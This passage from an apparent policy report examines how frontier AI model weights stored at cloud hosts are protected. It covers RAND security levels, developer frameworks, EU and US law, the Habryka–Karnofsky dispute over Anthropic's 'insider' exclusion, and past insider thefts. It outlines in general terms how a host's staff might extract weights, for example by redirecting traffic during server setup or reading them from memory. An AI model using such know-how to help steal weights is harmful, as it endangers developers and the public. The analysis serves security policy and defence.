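RAND also limits how many people can access the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. A host's staff count toward these limits, so if two hosts each had ten engineers who could copy the weights, none of the developer's own employees could do so. The experts disagreed about the limits. Some wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

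Giving many people access to model weights is less dangerous if the output is restricted. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can send any program to a server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a two-terabyte model at that rate would take about 570 years. A thief could compress the weights to a quarter of that size and still have a fairly good model, but copying them would take more than 140 years.

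A cloud host cannot put every copy behind such a connection, because it has to load complete weights onto new servers when demand rises. RAND allows this if several people, including a senior executive, approve a set number of copies in advance. The system that distributes those copies then becomes one of the most important things to protect, and on Bedrock that system belongs to Amazon.

One SL3 rule, "No third-party service has access to the weights," might exclude Bedrock altogether. Read literally, it would let a developer rent machines and run its own model on them, but would not let Amazon run the model from accounts that only Amazon can access. The rule may have a narrower purpose, such as keeping outside software tools away from the weights. RAND also lists models that a separate organisation runs independently among the situations that need protection, which suggests it did not mean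 to forbid all such arrangements.

SL3 also requires a programme against insider threats. The developer checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to weights every six months, and gives outside testers an employee's login to see what they could steal. To protect the host's copy of the weights, these measures would also have to cover the host's engineers, but RAND wrote them for the developer's own organisation.

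At SL4, the developer physically separates the weights from the outside world. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not do this but that a "boutique" service might. The developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and cables or other hardware limit the data leaving that area each year to a small fraction of the weights' size, perhaps 5%. Third parties may never enter the protected area or have access to the weights, so a host's technicians would have to stay out unless the developer treated them as part of its own organisation.

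SL4 also includes vetting investors so that they cannot pressure the developer into weakening its security. RAND suggests starting from US government guidelines on foreign ownership, but notes that these have a different purpose. The guidelines could help a developer assess a foreign state's fund, but they are little help in assessing an American cloud company to which the developer owes $110 billion.

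The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Encryption and a locked building may not be independent layers if the same host controls both the encryption keys and the building's locks, because a thief who recruits the right manager there might defeat both.

### SL4 and SL5 since 2024

Anthropic once planned to reach SL4 on its own as its models became more dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that in February 2026 the company moved SL4 from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it adopted expensive safeguards and its competitors did not. It kept its existing ASL-3 Security Standard and promised to try to match any competitor that adopts more effective safeguards at a similar cost.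 This weakens the case for expecting SL4 from its hosts soon, since a developer can hardly demand more security from a supplier than it has committed to itself.

In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national programme to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a group of companies and security specialists, is trying to make the level available before anybody needs it. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said in the talk *Security* that the task force had about 40 members in May 2025 and hoped to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, its technical group alone had 100 people, and the task force was aiming for 2028 or 2029.

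*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Under this draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in enclosures on that network that run only tested and signed code. Each enclosure occupies a single site, and the cables leading out of it are too slow for copying a model out. Larger transfers require encrypted drives.

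The draft allows only people with the highest of five clearance levels to enter the protected areas unescorted, and requires at least two of them to be present at all times. A vendor's technician replacing a broken disk would need a cleared escort, who would stay for the whole visit and log everything the technician did. The developer would also have main contractors pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors, and would investigate suppliers further down the chain.

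Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Chips now on sale do not fully provide this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of it, and chipmakers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. This gap matters more when the potential attacker is the host rather than a distant hacker, because the host's staff can touch the machines. Chipmakers need years to design such features, so developers have to ask for them well before buying the chips.

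The SL5 draft covers training and internal use, particularly by a company close to automating its own AI research. A model on the isolated network could not also answer customers' requests through Bedrock or Azure, so a developer that adopted the draft would have to keep its most capable models for internal use or release them under weaker protection. RAND proposed special hardware that could serve customers without ever releasing the weights, but knew of no working example.

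The draft's provisional list of contributors includes OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, a former security chief of Google Cloud and the security chief of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. No one on it lists Amazon or Microsoft as an employer. Both companies may have contributed without being named, but the standard depends on data-centre design, so it will be hard to adopt without the companies that own most of the data centres.

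Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five separate security levels for research secrets, matched to the same attackers as the levels for weights, and accept that a company might hold its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. At level 3, the developer divides its research into compartments, lists who may enter each, and monitors information passing between them. An engineer on loan from a cloud partner could then work on faster inference without seeing the training methods. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would make the broad technical exchanges that FTC staff described almost impossible.

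### Whose models the companies' frameworks cover

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. The controls include restricted access, checks on the software supply chain and independent audits. The framework has no separate rule for copies on a partner's machines. The listed controls are mostly measures OpenAI takes in its own systems, though the promise to protect a model could be read as covering every copy.

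The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for Google's own models. Google also hosts Claude, but the framework does not commit Google to protecting Claude's weights at any particular level.

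The frameworks that Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 cover the models each company develops itself. Microsoft promises to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to SL3. If a Microsoft model and an equally capable OpenAI model ran in the same data centre, this promise would cover only the Microsoft model. Azure's general security or the companies' private contract might still protect OpenAI's model equally well or better.

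Nvidia's framework likewise covers the models Nvidia develops. The company releases many of these for anyone to download, so it has little reason to guard their weights. Its chips have much more effect on the security of other companies' models, but the framework does not cover that effect.

When one company's model is stored on another company's machines, neither company's security framework fully covers it. The developer's framework covers the model but contains little about the host, and the host's framework covers different models. The companies may have settled this in their contracts, which are not public.

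### What the law adds

European law comes closest to covering a host's copy of the weights. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. If that company rents the infrastructure from a host, it appears to remain responsible for how well the host secures it.

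The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply with the Act. Williams and Freund say its safety and security chapter makes the Act's requirements concrete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights, to restrict physical access to data centres, and to use confidential computing where feasible. They also agree to background checks for employees and contractors who could obtain the weights. A complete register has to include a host's data centres, so the code covers a partner's copy even though the partner has made no commitment about that model.

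California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer uses cybersecurity to prevent anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by promising only SL2 and delivering it.

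SB 53 applies to the company that trains the model. Amazon has duties under the law if it trains a large enough model itself, but hosting Claude doesn't add any. Anthropic's duty continues when its weights are on Amazon's machines, and how much that duty requires of Amazon depends largely on Anthropic's own framework. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. A promise that appears only in its better-known voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable in the same way.

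Both the code and SB 53 refer to "unreleased" weights. The word most naturally means weights that the public cannot download, which would include the weights of a model sold through Bedrock. If it meant only the weights of models that customers cannot yet use, most of the copies on cloud hosts' machines would lose this protection when the model launched.

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act places the duty on large developers. It takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025, but the governor signed it on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's.

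The table separates what the law requires from what companies have promised, and shows what neither covers specifically.

| Framework | Binding duty | Voluntary promise | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Provider must secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Signatories register all storage locations, encrypt weights and check contractors | Host's own duty to protect another company's weights |
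| California's SB 53 | Large developer must publish and follow a plan to secure unreleased weights | None | Minimum security level; copies on a partner's machines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, from January 2027 | None | Similar to California's |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None by itself | Stronger controls for its most dangerous models | Copies on a partner's machines |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None by itself | SL2 to SL4 recommended for Google's models | Claude and other hosted models |
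| Microsoft, February 2025 | None by itself | Protection for its own high-risk models | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None by itself | Protection for its own frontier models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Bedrock |
| Nvidia | None by itself | Risk assessment of its own models | Other companies' models on its chips |

A company's promise can become binding in California if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Cloud companies also have general security duties under other laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive on essential services, but these duties are not specific to model weights.

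### A developer at SL4 with a host at SL3

RAND's security levels describe how well a system protects model weights. Suppose a developer has brought its own systems up to SL4, but a cloud company at SL3 also holds a usable copy of the same model. RAND warns that a thief can still steal a less secure copy, however good the other defences are. Against an intelligence agency, the model is therefore protected only to SL3.

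To illustrate how much the developer's effort achieves, suppose an operation of the SL4 size has a 40% chance of stealing the weights from a system at SL3 and a 5% chance of stealing them from one at SL4. Suppose also that success against one company does not affect the chance of success against the other.

| Developer | Host | Thief attacks only the easier target | Thief attacks both |
|---|---|---|---|
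| SL3 | SL3 | 40% | 64% |
| SL4 | SL3 | 40% | 43% |
| SL4 | SL4 | 5% | About 10% |

If the thief can tell which target is easier, the developer's upgrade makes this model no safer until the host upgrades too. If the thief attacks both, the developer's upgrade alone cuts the chance of theft by about a third, and upgrading both cuts it by more than four-fifths. The developer's upgrade also protects anything the developer has not given to the host, such as unreleased models and research.

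The gap matters much less against criminals. SL3 should defeat a gang of ten professionals with a million dollars, so an SL3 host is adequate for a model that only gangs would want. The gap also matters less if the host's machines can run the model without letting anyone there read the weights. Protection would then depend mainly on the chips and software, and Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips are still not fully protected against physical attack.

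The developer could also withhold its most dangerous model from the weaker host and run it elsewhere, as Anthropic does with Mythos on Microsoft's Foundry. If the developer rents the machines it uses instead, the model's safety depends on the security of their owner. A developer that trains its models in a cloud company's data centres cannot withhold them from that company.

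## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

A developer that has to put its weights on a cloud company's machines can still promise to protect them there, but the promise is much weaker if it excludes theft by the cloud company's own staff. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to guard Claude's weights against spies from other companies. That promise did not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, and an Amazon manager with such access could count as either a corporate spy or an insider.

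### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under that standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." These attackers include activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws unknown to the defenders).

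Anthropic narrowed the promise further in a footnote to the words "internal employees". It would guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but would not promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can ask for temporary access. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer who can log in to a server running Claude counts as sophisticated. Anthropic did not define the word "insider".

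Most of this exclusion was new. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a minor revision and states that before 14 May 2025 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk.

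Later that month Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud providers among the routes a thief might take. The company also required partners to adopt security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, approval for access and "insider threat protections".

### Three meanings of "insider"

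A reader of the policy could define insiders by employer, by permission to handle the weights, or by access to the machines. The table shows whether Anthropic's promise would cover theft by each person under each definition.

| Thief | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders are people authorised to handle weights | Insiders are people with access to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who works with the weights | No | No | No |
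| Amazon engineer authorised to handle the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon technician who can open the server but has no permission to handle the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon executive without that permission who orders a theft | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. The text supports this reading best. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and when it explained the exclusion, it counted only employees. A separate clause covered hosts and required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

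Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defined insiders as people with authorised access, whoever employs them. He argued that such people are hard to guard against for similar reasons everywhere, and that a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and well vetted. The second point is less reassuring about a cloud provider, because Anthropic does not hire the provider's engineers. Karnofsky also cited a US government web page on insider threats that seemed to support his definition. Anthropic's demand for "insider threat protections" at its partners lends the definition some support too, since the insiders there must be the partners' staff.

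A search for the word "insider" in RAND's report on weight security reportedly found that the report nearly always uses employees as its example. But one passage says "e.g., company employees", so the term could also include people who aren't employees.

Taken literally, the footnote fits the third definition, because it refers to access to "systems" rather than to the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with permission to handle the weights. He had asked around and still did not know why the footnote used the broader wording.

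The definitions cover very different numbers of people. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka guessed that Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. He and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no figure, but thought that Anthropic's staff would outnumber outsiders in the group. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, which surprised Habryka because it implied that some did. Habryka later lowered his estimate of how many people had both opportunity and motive to hundreds, or perhaps only tens.

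These are personal guesses, but the size of the group matters. If each member independently had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. The 22% figure is too high for a group made up mostly of technicians, since someone who can only touch a server would find theft much harder than someone with permission to copy its files.

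### Espionage by a company that is also a host

Habryka's argument has four premises: that Anthropic promised to withstand espionage by rival companies; that its weights are in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft; that an executive at one of those companies could order a team to get at the machines; and that physical access to the machines would be enough to extract the weights. If all four are true, Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

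The premise about rivals is strong if "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic named corporate espionage teams without excluding any company. Google trains Gemini, so it has more use for Claude's weights than most companies. Habryka remarked that Toyota would hardly know what to do with them.

But the exception for about ten well-resourced groups might apply to the hosts. Habryka rejected this because a host would need neither a government's backing nor a new zero-day to steal from its own building. He also thought that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. His point about zero-days is weak, because Anthropic defined these groups by their capabilities, not by the method they would need, and Google certainly has the money and the skill.

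Anthropic's reason for the exception also fits the hosts fairly well. It expected its model not to meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm, and a company that trains its own frontier models gains little dangerous ability from a copy of Claude. Still, Anthropic could have named its three largest hosts if it had meant to exempt them. The premise is therefore the more natural reading, though not the only possible one.

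The premise about the location of the weights holds for Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and both models required ASL-3 protection. Whether the premise holds for Microsoft depends on the model, because Microsoft can sell access through Foundry to a Claude model that runs elsewhere.

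Jason Clinton of Anthropic had answered the accusation by saying that the standard applied in every cloud. Habryka asked whether this meant that nobody at the three companies could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. If so, he said, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. That is a different defence, because it relies on Anthropic not having to stop certain people at those companies.

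### An order from an executive

Habryka imagined an executive telling a team to extract Claude's weights. The team could alter the building's entry records and redirect network traffic during a new server's setup so that the weights went to a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these data centres, or access logs that the host could not tamper with. Even if it did, he thought, it could hardly check that the host was telling the truth about where the servers were.

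The people who run a data centre can do more there than its customers can. But carrying out an order like this would require several people to commit a crime, and any of them could report it.

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such a theft, but only a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The year ended in November 2026 with no attempt publicly known. This is weak evidence about whether he or the more doubtful Karnofsky was right, because even at 6%, no attempt was by far the most likely outcome, and a successful thief would try to keep the theft secret.

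In an argument on Twitter, Habryka described conditions under which Microsoft might profit from stealing Claude. He supposed that 30% of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best model, that a stolen copy of Claude made having the best model 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of Microsoft's value, so the theft would be profitable if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, with prison for the executives involved, and that nobody would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with, as far as he could tell, much less to gain.

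Hodak's objection is a good reason to think an attempt unlikely, but it does not rebut the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, because Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams in general, not only those likely to try. Habryka himself thought an attempt unlikely and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He said he mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

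### Physical access to the servers

The last premise is technical. Habryka expected the team to copy the weights from a running server's memory. He cited a paper on confidential inference, co-written by Anthropic, that recommends protections most data centres did not yet have. One commenter cited AWS's Nitro system and objected that entering a server room does not give anyone access to the data on the servers. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

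Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but lacked permission to handle the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he was not personally confident. Neither side described a test on a server running Claude. The SL5 Task Force later found that AI chips on sale do not fully withstand physical attack. This supports Habryka's premise but falls far short of showing that the weights could be stolen "without too much difficulty", as he put it, so the premise remains plausible but unproven.

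Under Karnofsky's definition, only people with permission count as insiders, so the promise still includes protection against most executives and technicians at the hosts. Karnofsky accepted this and believed that Anthropic was protected against them, but Habryka thought that unlikely. The definition thus shifted their disagreement from the meaning of "insider" toward how hard the servers are to break into, which outsiders could not check.

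His definition also leaves a gap that an executive could use. An executive who sent a technician to tamper with a server would be an attacker whom Anthropic had promised to stop. It would be easier to order an authorised engineer to make the copy, but the thief would then be a sophisticated insider, whom the promise did not cover. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic would still treat such a theft as a security incident, but that affects how the company would respond, not whether it could have prevented the theft.

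Another commenter saw a similar problem with ordinary criminals, who typically break in by taking over an employee's account. The commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime if the exclusion of insiders covered much of its technical staff. Anthropic's controls reduce this problem. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen password would not get a thief access. But a cloud company runs the equivalent checks itself, and its executives can give orders to the people who approve access.

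### Changes in 2026

Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or of the officer responsible for the policy, and try to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. Karnofsky said he would press for that clarification. Habryka preferred that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud providers. Otherwise, he suggested, it could use a different word for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider".

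The next update was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. Four smaller revisions had followed by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adopts none of Habryka's remedies, and its change log entries for 2026 don't mention insiders or partners. Anthropic used "insiders" in a new sense, covering AI systems as well as people, when it promised to watch for suspicious behaviour inside the company.

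| Document | Corporate espionage | Insiders with access to systems that process weights | Definition of "insider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Promise applies | Excluded | None |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Protections apply | Excluded | None |
| Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Not named; Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Not excluded by name; recommendations for the industry cover employees and contractors at the highest capability level | None |
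| Risk Report, August 2026 | Protections apply | Excluded | Not known |

Version 3 of the policy moved the list of attackers into the regular risk reports, which made the promise easier to change. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with what a risk report describes, or else to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. It can therefore weaken a protection without breaking this commitment, as long as it reports the change.

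Anthropic also changed its reason for excluding sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it argued that the dangers it was guarding against did not warrant protection from such insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them, or the most capable states, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." That admission seems to strengthen Habryka's claim that a determined insider at a host could succeed, provided that the host's staff count as insiders.

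The February report lists ten notable security controls, and some would do little against the cloud provider hosting the weights. One lets only approved software run on Anthropic employees' devices, which would not hinder an Amazon engineer. Another stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's secure area, but it relies on the cloud platform's own tools. An executive who could get those tools changed might be able to turn this control off.

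Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company again included corporate espionage and excluded sophisticated insiders. It said no frontier developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable states. It expected the problem to grow because it was adding computing capacity at providers whose security varied in quality. This is close to Habryka's starting point that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies hosting them.

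Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern hosts. Since April 2026, the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors has been able to request an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web found that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

Habryka's formal accusation is weaker against Anthropic's 2026 documents than against its 2025 policy. He could quote a promise in the policy and argue that Anthropic had broken it, but a critic of the later reports has to show that they misdescribe the company's security. His premises about where the weights are and about an executive's power over a data centre still hold. No one has publicly tested his premise about physical access, and his premise about rivals still depends on a word that Anthropic has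 not defined.

### Companies that accept the same safety rules

Version 3.4 gives another answer to whether a developer must defend itself against its hosts. In it, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers should protect their weights roughly to RAND's SL4, with defences that stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights."

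If Google, Amazon and Microsoft all belonged to such a regime, a developer could meet the recommendation without being able to stop any of them from stealing its weights. This makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, because a company that has to satisfy the same outside reviewers before it uses a dangerous model adds less danger by stealing one than a terrorist group would. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2025, saying he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that theft by a cloud company would not add much risk until models became more capable.

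The passage is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, so the passage does not excuse any host today. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough. Nobody has set up such a system for the three cloud companies.

Even under such a regime, a developer would have two reasons to worry about its hosts. A rival that stole the weights and obeyed every safety rule could still take the developer's customers. And a company's membership in the regime would not bind a technician who sold a copy to someone outside it. Anthropic's recommendations for the same capability level address part of this danger: developers should ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe.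 Anthropic names "employees and contractors" as insiders, including the chief executive. A cloud company is a contractor in the ordinary commercial sense, but Anthropic did not say whether a cloud company's engineers count as insiders.

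## Thefts by insiders and partners in other industries

A cloud engineer who copied Claude's weights would be misusing access that came with the job. Nobody is publicly known to have done this, but people have stolen centrifuge designs, chip data and turbine software in much the same way. Court records and databases of past thefts give some idea of who steals and how much a business relationship helps them.

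### Prosecuted thefts of intellectual property

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime in the United States since 2002. It counts current and former employees, contractors and business partners as insiders, so a cloud provider's engineer could qualify.

Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, studied 48 insider thefts, all of which led to prosecutions. Three-quarters of the thieves were current employees, and 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing company. 56% took material within a month of leaving. Nearly three-quarters had permission to use what they stole, and none relied on system administrator privileges.

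The typical thief in this sample took familiar work to a new employer. A host's technicians, by contrast, control machines but may know little about what is on them. The sample includes no administrators, which is mildly reassuring about hosts, but few companies before 2011 kept their most valuable secrets in another company's cloud.

In 27 of the cases the thief acted mostly alone. In the other 21, a leader recruited people or worked for an outside organisation. More than half of these leaders could reach only part of what they wanted, so they had to find accomplices or ask for more access. One got assigned to a special project a few weeks before leaving the country with a company laptop. A partner's engineer with broad access to a developer's research would not need these steps, each of which gives the victim a chance to notice.

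Thefts for foreign companies and governments followed a similar pattern. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) found 29 such cases in a CERT database of more than 700 insider crimes. Full-time employees committed 25 of the thefts and a contractor committed one. The thief's job status was unknown in the other three. Where the researchers knew the method, no thief used malicious software or exploited a technical flaw. Thieves without authorised access bribed colleagues, stole their passwords or tricked them.

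One of the 26 people whose status is known was a contractor. This is only weak evidence that partners play a small part in this kind of theft, because the sample is tiny. Even if CERT had drawn the 26 at random, the result would be consistent with a true contractor share anywhere from almost zero to about 20%.

Partners appear more often in CERT's figures for all insider crimes. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) traced 45 of more than 300 cases (at most 15%) to business partners. Contractors and temporary staff were responsible for 34 of these, and employees of companies that provided an outsourced service were responsible for 11. Most of the 45 cases involved fraud or sabotage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) puts the share at 20% but gives no sample size.

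Cloud companies only partly fit CERT's definition of a partner. Weiland and colleagues included firms that need access to a client's proprietary data or internal systems to do their work, but left out ordinary suppliers, such as a bank that has the company as one of its customers. A cloud company sells a standard service, as a bank does, but it also stores the client's secrets.

One of CERT's cases shows how far access can spread through subcontractors. A telecommunications company hired a law firm, which used a document-imaging company to copy confidential papers. An employee of the imaging company asked a nephew, a student, to help, and the nephew posted trade secrets online. The Software Engineering Institute put the loss at about $25 million in what appears to be the same case. The telecommunications company had no agreement with the nephew and probably did not know he was handling its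 papers.

### What Verizon's third-party figure measures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the latest figures on partners. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects data each year from almost a hundred organisations that investigate or insure against computer crime. The report examines more than 31,000 security incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data without permission.

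Third parties had some involvement in 48% of the breaches. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives the previous year's figure as 30%, double the 15% of the year before. Verizon counts much more than theft by partners. According to TechTarget, its categories include attacks through a flaw in a vendor's software and break-ins at a vendor that stores the victim's data. If hackers got into a developer's own servers through a flaw in software it had bought, Verizon would count the breach as involving a third party even though no partner had access to anything.

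Verizon classified 3% of breaches as privilege misuse, meaning deliberate abuse of access, and 61% as system intrusion, its label for the more complex kinds of hacking. In the information sector, which includes software companies, insiders were involved in 11% of 1,099 breaches, including honest mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person.

CERT and Verizon seem to disagree about whether insiders or outsiders are the main danger because they count different things. CERT selected only crimes by insiders, so its figures don't measure how often outsiders steal. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon counted. A ransomware gang will attack almost any company that might pay, while someone who wants a particular trade secret has to find a person or machine with access to it.

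Neither source gives the chance that a particular partner will leak a secret. The share of breaches that involve third parties doesn't show how common those breaches are. If the share is 48%, about one company in 200 has a third-party breach each year in an industry where 1% of companies have a breach, compared with about one in ten in an industry where 20% do. Calculating the risk from cloud hosts would require a count of the companies that entrust valuable secrets to a host, including those that never lose any, and nobody has published one.

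### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Before a theft enters a database like CERT's, the victim must notice it, identify the thief and usually report it, and a prosecutor or the victim must take it to court. The Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that its figures leave out insiders who completely avoided detection. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) also excludes cases that courts dismissed or the parties settled. Two companies with a valuable partnership have a strong reason to settle quietly, so excluding settled cases may remove many of those most relevant to investors.

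Uneven detection can distort the recorded share of thefts by partners as well as the total. Suppose employees commit 80 thefts and partners' staff commit 20. If the victims detect half of the thefts by their own employees but only a quarter of those at their partners, where they cannot inspect the logs, they will find 40 thefts by employees and five by partners' staff. Partners would then account for 11% of the known thefts, although they committed 20% of all thefts. Their share could instead be overstated if companies dismissed dishonest employees quietly but reported dishonest contractors to the police.

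The way victims discover thefts also skews the record of known cases. Among Moore and colleagues' cases in which the discoverer was known, nontechnical employees made 72% of the discoveries. Some companies learned of a theft when a new competitor appeared or the thief tried to sell to their customers. In one case, former colleagues saw the thief demonstrating a slightly altered copy of their product at a trade show. An intelligence agency that used a stolen model in secret would not be caught this way.

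Moore and colleagues warned that their findings could not be generalised with any confidence. Their sample is useful for learning how thefts happen, but not how common they are. Individual cases have the same limitation, but in four of them enough is known about the business relationship to see what it contributed to the theft.

### A. Q. Khan at a centrifuge subcontractor

In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the form used in reactors and bombs.

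Khan worked for a subcontractor and had a limited security clearance, but his job soon gave him access beyond it. He visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, and in the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. The designs were among the most sensitive documents in the project, but the partners gave him access because they needed someone who knew both the language and the metallurgy.

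Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan, saw secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned their superiors, who did little. In October 1975, after Khan had asked other companies suspicious questions, FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December with copied designs and lists of the firms that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

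A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but only of attempted espionage, for letters he had sent from Pakistan asking for more information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium with centrifuges based on the stolen designs. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 2004 Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

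The victim thus had two warnings before Khan left, neither from a technical alarm. The case also shows that stolen information can spread further than the first thief's employer or government intended.

### A SanDisk engineer in Toshiba's factory

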